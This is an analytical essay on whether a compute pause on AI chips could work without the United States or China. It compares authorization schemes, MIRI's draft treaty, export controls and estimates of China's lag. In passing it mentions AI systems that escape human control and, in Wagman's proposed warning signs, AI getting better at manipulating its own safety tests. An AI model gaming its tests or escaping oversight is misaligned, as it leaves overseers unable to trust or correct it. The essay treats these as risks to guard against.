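# Whether a compute pause can work without the United States or China

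## The proposed pause scheme and what it asks of the United States and China

A compute pause is a temporary cut in the computing power available for artificial intelligence. Developers train and run their largest AI systems on specialized chips, often tens of thousands of them in one data center. Without these chips, a developer cannot build a leading-edge system. People who fear that AI may soon become too powerful to control have therefore looked for ways to slow it by restricting the chips. One idea is an authorization scheme in which AI chips would stop computing unless designated bodies kept sending them fresh cryptographic signatures (digital approvals that nobody can forge without a secret key).

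No country has adopted such a scheme, and engineers have not yet built much of the hardware it needs. It would apply only to chips that carry the mechanism. The United States and China are the two leading AI powers, so it matters what a pause could still achieve if one or both refused to join, or joined and later left.

### Buterin's soft pause

Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, gives the version with the most definite numbers in *d/acc*. The label stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", a program of speeding up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines and secure software, without handing more power to central authorities. AI safety researchers had objected that this could take half a century, while superintelligent AI might be a few years away, so somebody also had to slow the dangerous work down. Buterin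 found the objection compelling and considered what regulation he would support if the risk were high and the time short.

Buterin's first answer was legal liability. People harmed by an AI system could sue its users, the firms that deploy it, its developers, and perhaps even the owners of badly secured equipment that the AI had hijacked. Liability does not go out of date as quickly as a rule about training costs, but it does not cover militaries, which Buterin considered the most likely source of a catastrophe. The pause is his fallback if he becomes convinced that liability is too weak. Governments would develop the ability beforehand to cut the world's available computing power by about 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical moment. He guessed that a year of "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

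Under Buterin's scheme, manufacturers would build a trusted module into industrial-scale AI hardware. Each week, the module would need a signature from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. If any signature were missing, the hardware would stop. The signatures would be the same for every device, so the bodies could not stop one country's chips while leaving another's running. Buterin does not name the bodies.

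Under the three-out-of-three rule, any one signing body can start a pause by not signing, while a government that wants its data centers running needs all three to cooperate. The central issue for Washington and Beijing is that each would have to give organizations outside its control the power to shut down its most valuable computers, including its military's.

Laptops and other consumer hardware would stay outside the scheme. Buterin also has a political reason for stopping short of 100 percent, which is to avoid "forcing draconian measures on small countries against their will". So the scheme leaves some room for small states, but not large ones, to stay out.

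Buterin did not want one camp to impose the pause on another. He objected to former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States race to a decisive lead and then force China to accept a limit on its computers. If anyone has to accept limits, Buterin wrote, everyone should do so "on an equal footing". His view has not softened. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) attacks a plan, defended by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which safety-minded AI companies pull as far ahead as they can, pause among themselves at the critical point, and use their lead to make AI safe. Buterin objects that every side believes it is the good one. A pause that one bloc designs to hold back its rival might still do some good, but it would not be the pause he proposed.

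A critic told Buterin that the idea was naive without military enforcement, which the critic said would never come. According to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, Buterin agreed that it was daunting but thought it less difficult than other pauses because states would make the important decisions before the dangerous period began. A state that defected would then have to manufacture new hardware, which takes months. This is a fair answer for a country that joins and later leaves, though a delay of months is short compared with a pause of one or two years. It does not address a country that never joined, whose chips would not have the module. Buterin concedes something similar about slowing technology in general in his own essay. He writes that in a world without totalitarian control, whoever cheats most gets ahead, and that restraint can hold for a time, as it has with nuclear weapons,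 but not forever.

### The Compute Pause Button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a second, narrower design, a "Compute Pause Button" that would block training runs above a set size. Size is the total number of arithmetic operations in a run, measured in FLOP. The paper cites figures from regulatory proposals, including 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster of chips.

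Nvidia's H100 chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format common in AI training, so a cluster at that second limit amounts to about 100,000 H100s. Analysts use the same chip as a yardstick for adding up different hardware. A chip with twice the capacity of an H100 counts as two H100-equivalents. The units also make it possible to see what a cut of 90 to 99 percent would do. At full speed such a cluster would finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 116 days. With a tenth of its chips the same run would take more than three years, and with a hundredth nearly 32. (Real clusters run well below full speed, so all three figures are too low.)

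Al Ramiah and colleagues combine limits built into the hardware, a tracking system for chips and their buyers, and laws on production and export. They think a pause would collapse if any of the three were missing. The part closest to Buterin's scheme is offline licensing. Each license lets a chip perform a set number of operations, after which its owner must get a new license from a regulator or treaty body. The license can arrive on a physical medium, so the method also works in data centers without an internet connection.

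This kind of license can belong to a particular chip, and the issuing body could refuse to renew it if, for instance, someone moved the chip to a prohibited country. A partial coalition, meaning states that adopt the scheme while the United States, China or both stay outside, could use such licenses to stop some chips and keep its own running. Buterin's shared signatures would not allow this. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also punish violators by cutting them off from chipmaking machines, design software and technical support. They do not assume the political will for any of this exists.

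The two designs also differ in how much they would disrupt ordinary users. The same chips train new systems and run existing ones, so a soft pause would interrupt most everyday use of AI along with the dangerous research. A cap on training runs would leave far more everyday use unaffected. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, also aims to keep current, safe applications available while halting dangerous advances. A government deciding whether to join could care about disruption to everyday use as much as about who holds the keys.

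### Hardware that does not yet exist

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the computer scientist Samar Ansari (2026) grades twenty mechanisms for governing compute by how close they are to deployment, from "currently deployable" through "near-term" and "requires R&D" to "speculative". Inspectors can already visit data centers, utilities can meter their power use, and governments can restrict chip exports. Research and development is still needed for off-switches inside the chip, remote disablement, and a counter that tallies a chip's operations securely enough for use in a treaty.

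The off-switch is at least well specified on paper. The most detailed design, which Ansari takes from the researcher James Petrie, puts thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of logic that the chip needs. A block counts down an allowance as the chip works and shuts off that logic if the allowance reaches zero before a valid license arrives. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up about half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari suspects that the blocks would need more transistors than this once designers add protection against physical attack.

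Joint control by several parties, which would make the scheme international, gets the lowest grade. It has no prototype, and nobody has settled how to choose the signatories, how they should manage their keys, or what should happen when one fails to respond. The last question is especially hard for Buterin's scheme, in which a missing signature tells chips to stop, because a chip cannot distinguish a deliberate refusal from a power failure or a siege at the signing body's headquarters.

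The other difficulty is how long such mechanisms would take to develop and deploy. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them for their chips, and that sufficiently wide deployment would take another four years. If work began at the end of 2026, the hardware would be in general use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Al Ramiah and colleagues report that manufacturers could add offline licensing to existing chips within about a year through a firmware update (a change to the chip's built-in software), but they rate its resistance to tampering as low. The H100 has some useful security features, but Nvidia designed them to protect customers who share a cloud server, and they do not stop an owner who attacks the chip itself.

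A pause in the next few years would therefore depend on fairly weak locks. They might hold against a company, but they look much less likely to hold against a great power that had decided to leave, since it would have both the chips and the specialists. Hardened chips would be better. Ansari thinks that even a state laboratory could not break into thousands of them one by one, and worries more about a state planting a hidden flaw during design or manufacturing, which would compromise a whole production run at once.

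### Where AI chips come from

A design firm, most prominently Nvidia in the United States, works out a chip's circuits with specialized software. A foundry then manufactures the chip. TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States dominate the manufacturing of advanced chips.

The foundry buys wafers, which are thin discs of very pure silicon, from suppliers such as Shin-Etsu and Sumco in Japan or Siltronic in Germany. It prints the circuits onto each wafer with light, layer by layer, in a process called lithography. The finest features need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells machines that use it. *Building the Pause Button*, a guide to the supply chain by the campaign group PauseAI, puts the price of a lithography machine at about $200 million.

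Most leading AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. The main producers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Finally, a manufacturer joins the memory and processor into one unit, a step called advanced packaging, in which TSMC also leads.

A chokepoint is a step with so few suppliers that they could deny it to others. Governments already use chokepoints through export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips or chipmaking equipment to named countries or firms. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the Netherlands requires a permit to export EUV machines. These controls are sometimes evaded. Parekh (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *AI* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told two US House committees in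 early December 2026 that Nvidia chips had been diverted to China.

An authorization scheme would use the same chokepoints to prevent the production of AI chips without the module. Foundries would refuse to make such chips, and their suppliers would refuse to provide the equipment for making them. The United States has the leading chip designers but needs Dutch lithography machines and buys much of its manufacturing and memory from Taiwan and South Korea. China designs its own AI chips and has a lithography company, SMEE, but cannot get ASML's EUV machines.

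### Who stays out, and when

A non-party is a state that never joined the agreement or has left it. If China is the only non-party, the coalition can include the leading chip designers, the main foundries and ASML. The uncontrolled chips are then those China already owns, smuggles in or makes for itself.

If China joins but the United States does not, the coalition loses the leading chip designers and the country with the most AI data centers. It could still include Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, on which American designers depend. If neither joins, the coalition would consist only of middle powers, meaning other states with real economic or technical weight. They would have several of the chokepoints but relatively little of the computing power.

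In all three cases, a state that never joins can run every chip it has from the first day of a pause. One that leaves later may own data centers full of chips containing the module, and would have to replace them, defeat the module or persuade the signing bodies to keep signing. But before leaving, it could help choose the signing bodies, learn how the module works, and stockpile older chips without one.

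### Three tests of whether a pause works

How far the pause cuts the world's AI computing power depends on coverage, the share of that power the scheme can switch off. If every covered chip stops, the percentage cut equals the coverage. Buterin's minimum of 90 percent therefore leaves at most a tenth of the world's computing power for all non-parties and exempt hardware combined, and the United States alone has far more than that.

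The remaining compute also matters more when it is in one place. Ten percent in one government's data centers might be enough for a frontier training run (one at or near the largest scale yet attempted), but the same amount scattered over millions of home computers would be very hard to use for that purpose.

The delay to the most advanced AI has to be measured separately, because a large cut in computing power may delay it very little. Suppose the leading developers stop for two years while a non-party one year behind them continues at its old pace. The non-party catches up after one year and ends the pause a year ahead, so the most advanced AI is delayed by only one year. The non-party might progress more slowly than this if it had been copying the leaders. If it was ahead to begin with, there is no delay unless the coalition can also deprive it of chips. Better algorithms shorten the delay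 further, since developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of ability.

Finally, the scheme would have to survive hostility from a great power outside it. A hostile government could order its chip designers to leave out the module, threaten members with tariffs or sanctions, or withhold money from a signing body. It could also offer members a better deal for leaving. Buterin's critic assumed that only military force could hold a pause together against such pressure. The chokepoints give a coalition another way to resist, if Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands are willing to use them against a country they may depend on for trade or defense.

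## The view that both countries must take part

Leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) believe that superintelligent AI built with today's methods would kill everyone. Its researchers think a halt needs both the United States and China at its center, and that most other countries matter much less. They argue that if only the cautious countries stop, the reckless ones will take the lead and build the same dangerous system, but worry less about it.

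### The draft agreement

The fullest statement of this view is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. The United States and China would be the first members of the executive council that ran it. The council could admit other powerful states later, but Scher and colleagues wanted few members so that the rules could change quickly. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had a council of 15, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Most decisions needed only a majority, so the other members could have outvoted the United States and China together. With only those two countries on the council, both would presumably have to agree to every decision.

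Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The ceiling is low, at about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so a hidden cluster just under the limit could break the ban only very slowly.

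These limits go out of date because, according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. To keep restricting the same level of ability, the members would have to lower the 16-chip limit to about five chips after one year and two after two. Eventually ordinary home computers would become dangerous. The draft therefore also bans research into better ways of building general AI systems.

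Under the proposed halt, inspectors would at first watch the chips in person while engineers worked on controls inside the chips, which makes it different from an authorization scheme. The halt could last for decades, compared with one or two years for Buterin's soft pause, and that difference affects which countries have to join.

### Six months, or a couple of years

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both figures measure the time to reach the point where the leaders stopped, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how much longer superintelligence would take. If the estimates are right, the United States and China could carry out a soft pause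 without anyone else, while a pause by the United States alone would lose its effect after around six months.

Both estimates rest on one source, a country comparison by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, which Scher and colleagues consulted in October 2025.

Later measurements of China's lag mostly support the six-month figure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind.

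Two months later the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which "all but erased" the American lead, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). Axios pointed to a test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), in which Kimi beat models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Hacking skills are more relevant to a pause meant to prevent catastrophes, and on those the government testers' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places the model significantly below the latest frontier systems.

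For models that anyone can download, of which Moonshot's are among the strongest, the most recent estimates of the lag are shorter. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on December 3. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI gives an average of four months since January 2026, corresponding to a gap of 8 points on its index of ability. But Epoch AI also reports that the top score on that index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would be about seven months of progress. The lag in months therefore depends a good deal on the method. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) forecasts a wider gap of up to nine months as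 export controls and other pressures take effect.

Six months is a reasonable middle estimate, though at the end of 2026 three months would be about as easy to defend as nine. All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, so they would not show a lead that a company had only in its private models.

The claim that other countries are a couple of years behind has much weaker support. Mistral Medium 3, a French model from May 2025, scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index, slightly above an Anthropic model less than seven months older. That suggests a lag of well under two years, but the uncertainty is large. The low end of Epoch's range for the French model is 124.9, roughly the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 from March 2023, which would mean a lag of more than two years. Epoch also classes Google DeepMind as both American and British, so a pact without Britain might leave out some of the leading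 researchers.

Mistral could buy chips and learn from what American and Chinese developers published. An outsider without either would probably take much longer, and MIRI's plan for non-parties depends on cutting off their access to both.

### Why smaller states can stay out

MIRI accepts that outsiders weaken the pact even if they never get close to superintelligence. Members have to monitor them. Early on, a few members would share the burden of monitoring many outsiders, which gives small countries with modest intelligence services a reason to wait. A member could also cheat by moving its forbidden research to a country that nobody inspects. Researchers might leave too, and since Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to this work, a few departures could help an outsider a lot. Companies abroad with no safety rules could undercut those inside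 the pact, which would then press their own governments to stay out.

MIRI thinks the pact can work without some countries, as long as all those with very large numbers of AI chips take part. If the United States, China and their close allies joined, other countries would find it virtually impossible to make leading AI chips. Outsiders' existing chips would gradually break or become obsolete. Inspections of members' data centers would stop outsiders from renting computing power there for forbidden work.

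Members would also ban imports of AI services from countries outside the agreement, which would make staying out much less profitable. "Do-not-assist" rules would forbid members' citizens and companies from helping banned research anywhere in the world, including through funding, teaching or equipment, and people who moved abroad to do such research would risk arrest. Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computers for approved uses, and poorer ones would get help with the costs.

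If an outsider tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would first impose sanctions, then launch cyber operations against the project, and then seize or disable its hardware. In extreme cases they might destroy it.

MIRI believes that a single reckless project anywhere could kill everyone, so an outsider is tolerable only if the treaty's members can stop it. North Korea, one of MIRI's own examples, left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* acknowledges that India, Pakistan and Israel, which never signed, acquired them too. The nuclear treaty has survived those four failures, but on MIRI's assumptions a superintelligence treaty might not survive even one.

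The threat of force also explains why the United States and China differ from other countries. Both have large numbers of chips, economies that would be very expensive to isolate, and nuclear weapons. An attack on a data center in either country could start a war. In effect, MIRI's position is that a country can safely stay out of a pause only if the others could force it to stop, and no coalition could count on forcing the United States or China to stop.

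### Amodei's condition

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to stop, also wants China included. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that AI was improving too fast for safety work to keep up. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies then agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. He asked for slower progress and said explicitly that this did not mean halting training.

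On December 6, Amodei wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause alone, but that they should join a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China" (quoted in International Business Times, *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development*, 2026). He put the chances of such a pause at "very low", especially of sustaining it for an extended period, but added that "we should try". He thinks a global pause could give safety researchers at least an extra year or two, about the length of Buterin's pause, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026).

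Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in not stopping while its competitors continue, but some of Amodei's critics accept the point too. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but doubts that Amodei has shown why a Chinese lead would be so dangerous. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination, and why it should outweigh manufacturing, energy or alliances. If a lead is worth less than Amodei thinks, a country that paused alone would give up less, but the other country could still build the dangerous system.

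Amodei expects a slowdown, which he considers more realistic than a pause. In this slowdown, democracies regulate their own companies, while chip controls and better security at AI labs hold China back enough that democracies can do so without falling behind. China also slows itself somewhat, because AI threatens the Communist Party's hold on power. The plan includes some negotiated restraint, but most of it would work without China's agreement, and parts of it would probably make that agreement harder to get.

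### The wartime comparison

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the halt to wartime alliances to try to explain why two such suspicious rivals might cooperate. Athens and Sparta fought Persia together. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan, and Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, allied with the Soviet Union after Germany invaded it. At its peak the Second World War cost the United States more than 40 percent of its annual output, so a halt could be expensive and still be possible. The two governments would not both have to be certain of the danger. MIRI imagines one of them fairly confident that superintelligence would be fatal and the other unsure enough to hesitate.

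The comparison does reflect the fact that a halt would restrain the great powers themselves. Nuclear nonproliferation is a weaker analogy here because it mainly keeps other countries from getting weapons that the great powers already have.

But the wartime partners could usually see the enemy coming, and some joined only after it had attacked. Stalin signed a pact with Hitler in 1939 and changed sides when Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. Governments would have to agree to a pause based on a forecast. MIRI concedes that a skeptic could call the threat unclear, not external, or possibly undefeatable, and it expects the danger to become clearer with time.

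I think the second of these objections is the hardest to answer.

The members of a pause would themselves be building what they feared. Each might hope to control it, and one that cheated could gain a decisive lead. Britain in 1941 had no such temptation. Partners in a pause would need to watch each other closely, so a pause resembles arms control more than an alliance.

Wartime alliances also tend to be short. MIRI itself writes that coalitions last only as long as the threat, and some end sooner. Chinese Nationalist and Communist troops were fighting each other again by January 1941, while Japan still occupied much of the country. By MIRI's dates, the Greek league against Persia, the Holy League against the Ottomans and the Crimean War alliance each lasted about two years. Two years would be long enough for a soft pause, but these alliances are a poor precedent for a halt of several decades.

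### A veto for each country

The main objection to requiring both countries is that either government can block the pause by refusing, and the other can then cite that refusal as a reason to continue. Beijing quickly rejected the AI slowdown plan in Amodei's September essay, which also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026).

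The reply is that either country can veto a pause whatever a treaty says. Scher and colleagues defend their two-country council as a reflection of where power already lies. If a Chinese company can reach the American frontier six months after an American halt, China can defeat the halt by continuing development, even if the treaty does not need its signature. Each country would also keep its veto after signing because it could later leave, although the draft would first require it to spend 12 months helping to neutralize its large chip clusters.

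Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not yet exist. They suggest starting with transparency and other confidence-building measures, then adding heavier obligations as governments become more worried. Work could then begin without a full agreement, but this gradual approach takes time. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, then after three years a developer could do with one chip what now takes 27.

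The case that a pause needs China is weaker than the case that it needs the United States. China can defeat a pause by staying out only if its developers are close behind the leaders, and their lag depends partly on chips and machines that other countries can withhold. If those countries could lengthen the lag from six months to two years, a soft pause could run its full length before Chinese developers caught up. The United States is already ahead, so it has no lag for other countries to lengthen.

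## The view that a coalition led by the United States can manage without China

The United States might be able to slow down AI development without China's consent if other countries can hold China back by withholding chips and chipmaking machines. The United States and its allies have most of the world's AI computing power and control most of the chokepoints in the chip supply chain. The United States could tighten its export controls to protect that lead, use the time to slow its own companies, and offer to ease the pressure on China if it joins the slowdown.

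Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, explains in *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) why supporters of this plan, which resembles Amodei's, want to act quickly. Anthropic and many American supporters of strict controls think that AI may soon start building its own successors, and that the United States therefore has limited time to use its lead.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that the United States regulate its own companies first and then try to extend the limits abroad. They argue that this would slow China even without new controls. Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, and may steal American algorithms, so weaker American models would give them less to copy.

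### Trade throttling

The most explicit plan for bringing China in is Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026). They predict that Beijing will reject any agreement on the pace of AI that keeps it permanently in second place. In an earlier essay for Lawfare, a publication on national security law, they argued that no trade concession would make up for losing an AI race, because the winner might gain unassailable military dominance and the loser could face annihilation if war broke out.

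A deal would therefore have to restrain both countries, and Goldstein and Salib want the United States to be ready to restrict trade with China if China refuses one. Cutting trade in AI chips, chipmaking equipment and rented computing power would matter most for a pause, because it would reduce what China could build outside a deal. Wider restrictions would put more pressure on the Chinese economy, but they would also hurt American buyers and invite more retaliation.

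The threat is meant to make refusing a deal worse for Beijing. At present China can turn one down and keep developing AI with imported chips, hoping to catch up while the Americans slow down. If its chip supply were throttled, it would have to compete with fewer chips and from further behind, so mutual limits should look better. But Washington would have to ease the chip controls once China signed, because otherwise the agreement would keep China in second place.

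Some American proposals closely resemble the deal that Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants "some constraints" on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) hints at how China might react. When its author remarked at a meeting in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build toward nuclear coordination, a counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

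Shlomit Wagman, a former chair of the risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, the international body against money laundering, suggests terms that might be easier to accept. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that the two governments agree on warning signs instead of a permanent limit on the speed of AI development. Both countries would slow or stop specified work if, for instance, AI systems began doing much more AI research by themselves or got better at manipulating their own safety tests. Cheating would have to be easy enough to detect, and the penalty for it, which could be throttling, severe enough that compliance made sense without trust.

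China can restrict trade too. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* lists access to Chinese critical minerals and magnets among the immediate problems that Washington was trying to solve in its dealings with Beijing. Goldstein and Salib's threat could still work if a trade fight hurt China more, but Washington would have to be willing to accept some of the harm itself. Rhodium thinks fear of retaliation will probably help keep the administration from committing fully to strict controls.

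A large lead could also make Washington less interested in a deal. Another Lawfare essay argues that two countries at rough parity should both want to cancel the race, since either might lose. Successfully throttling China would move them away from parity and make an American win look more likely. However, a lead over China gives no protection against an American system that escapes human control. That should persuade a government that fears such an accident to seek a deal anyway, but not one that mainly fears China.

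### Spending a lead on safety

A country that is ahead can use some of its lead to slow down while safety research catches up, and still be first. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes progress on safety from "capability restraint", the ability to hold development back when safety requires it.

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander estimated that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China. He thought this gave it a lead of one to two years, or half to all of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. On that estimate, a safety rule that set the United States back a few months would still leave it ahead.

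A lead over China may not be enough, however. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, points out in *Contain and verify* (2025) that a Chinese system able to disrupt American nuclear command even a small percentage of the time would be a serious problem, however good the American system was. Adler concludes that the United States would have to stop China from ever reaching some capabilities and confirm that it had given up trying. That might take a "truly dominant lead", which Adler thinks is far from assured.

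Few people in this debate support a slowdown that leaves China unconstrained. According to AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, when an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, explains the game theory for people who want slower AI for everyday reasons such as job losses. The situation is essentially a prisoner's dilemma, in which the United States gains by continuing if China slows down and loses by slowing down if China continues. China faces the same choice, so both continue even if both would prefer a mutual slowdown. Export controls are meant to avoid this outcome by forcing China to slow down.

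josefely separates the checks that one country can carry out alone from those that need the other's cooperation. Acting alone, either government can photograph data centers from space, estimate their power use and send spies. The United States can also follow sales of American chips. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, from a Georgetown University research center, examines ways of verifying where chips are, which could expose smuggling. But these methods are better at finding a data center than at showing what its chips are computing.

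To confirm that China had stopped a particular kind of training, a government would probably need people inside Chinese laboratories and data centers. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who would work beside laboratory and data center staff, question them and examine the hardware. Without such access, Washington could still learn enough to target its export controls.

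### Selling chips while threatening to withhold them

The United States has been loosening some of the controls this plan relies on. On December 8, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is similar to the H100 but has faster memory. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the best Nvidia chip then approved for China, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025).

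The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15. The bureau, which runs American export controls, had presumed that it would deny licenses for chips of this class, but it now reviews applications case by case. Sales to China must not delay American orders, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. Total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of those to customers in the United States.

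Before the rule appeared, McGuire estimated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The 50 percent cap makes sales on that scale unlikely, because Nvidia would first have to ship six million in the United States. McGuire's production figures suggest that Nvidia made only about three million chips in 2024 and 2025 combined, excluding the newer Blackwell line. If all of those had been H200s for American customers, China could have bought about 1.5 million. If four Chinese companies had split these equally, each could still have finished a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month at full speed.

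These sales are hard to reconcile with a pause. The United States can refuse to ship more chips, but it cannot take back the ones it has sold, and those chips have no module that would let a signing body stop them.

Supporters of throttling can reply that a threat to withhold chips works only on a country that wants to buy them. Case-by-case licensing also lets Washington approve fewer applications without writing a new rule. It is less clear how much Beijing would mind. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) says that China does not want the chips. But AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* reports that Chinese companies ordered more than two million H200s, and McGuire thinks that Beijing's earlier refusal of weaker Nvidia chips was almost certainly a bargaining tactic. The companies clearly want the chips,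 so a threat to withhold them could have some effect.

In November 2026 the administration tightened other controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule, written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, to stop Chinese companies from getting around the chip limits by renting computing power abroad. Data centers anywhere now need a license to provide "significant" computing power from advanced chips to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule took effect on November 19 and also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there. ChinaTechNews.com's *China-US tech tensions flare ahead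 of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reported that Beijing condemned the rule and promised to take any countermeasures necessary.

The new rule uses the tools of throttling, but its stated purpose is to stop evasion, and the announcement did not offer to relax it if China slowed its AI development. The day after it took effect, Trump said that only "older chips" should go to China and that "we don't mind if none go", according to The News International's *Trump says only older US chips should go to China* (2026). Officials had not defined "older". Trump also said that the two governments were discussing "a very comprehensive deal", but did not give its terms. The H200 licenses remained in place, and on December 2 Rhodium still treated their withdrawal as something a stricter administration might do.

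### Whether pressure makes China self-sufficient

Critics of the controls, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argue that they push China to build its own chip industry and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American technology. Trump has said much the same. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* supports this, saying that the October 2022 controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance.

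The reply is that selling chips no longer reverses that drive. Rhodium expects Beijing to continue it under either American policy, and McGuire thinks controls on chipmaking equipment still severely limit what Chinese factories can produce. Rhodium's scenarios allow a rough test by comparing the computing power installed in the United States with all that is available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad.

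| American policy | US advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell China access through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls and withdraw H200 licenses | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Even if the critics are entirely right that strict controls make Chinese chipmaking grow quickly and open sales make it grow slowly, on these estimates the American advantage in computing power in 2030 is fivefold under both policies. The controls would therefore leave the United States no worse off in relative computing power by 2030 than open sales would.

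The United States could lose leverage if China makes enough of its own chips, because China would then have less to fear from throttling. Washington would therefore do better to seek a deal while Chinese companies still want American chips. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a compromise in which the United States would sell China chips that match the quality of Chinese ones and keep a fixed advantage in computing power. That might slow the loss of leverage, but it would also give China more chips to use during a pause.

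### Whether a pause can outlast the lead

McGuire reports that the computing power needed for a frontier training run has grown about 4.2 times a year since 2018. At that rate, a sixfold advantage amounts to a lead of about 15 months, a twelvefold advantage to 21 months and a seventeenfold advantage to two years. Under strict controls, the United States might therefore have enough time for most or all of a soft pause.

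However, Chinese models trail American ones by only about six months on a middle estimate, much less than the difference in computing power would suggest. Copying American models probably explains part of this, so Chinese developers might need more than six months to catch up once the Americans had paused. But a threefold improvement in algorithms each year would make up for a twelvefold disadvantage in computing power in a little over two years, even if China got no new chips.

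A soft pause also uses up the American advantage immediately. If the United States starts with twelve times China's computing power and cuts its own by 90 percent, it has only 1.2 times as much. After a 99 percent cut, China has about eight times as much as the United States. The United States would still have its chips when the pause ended, but until then China could run larger experiments than anyone in the coalition. Slowing development while American companies use their chips for safety research would fit the idea of using a lead for safety much better.

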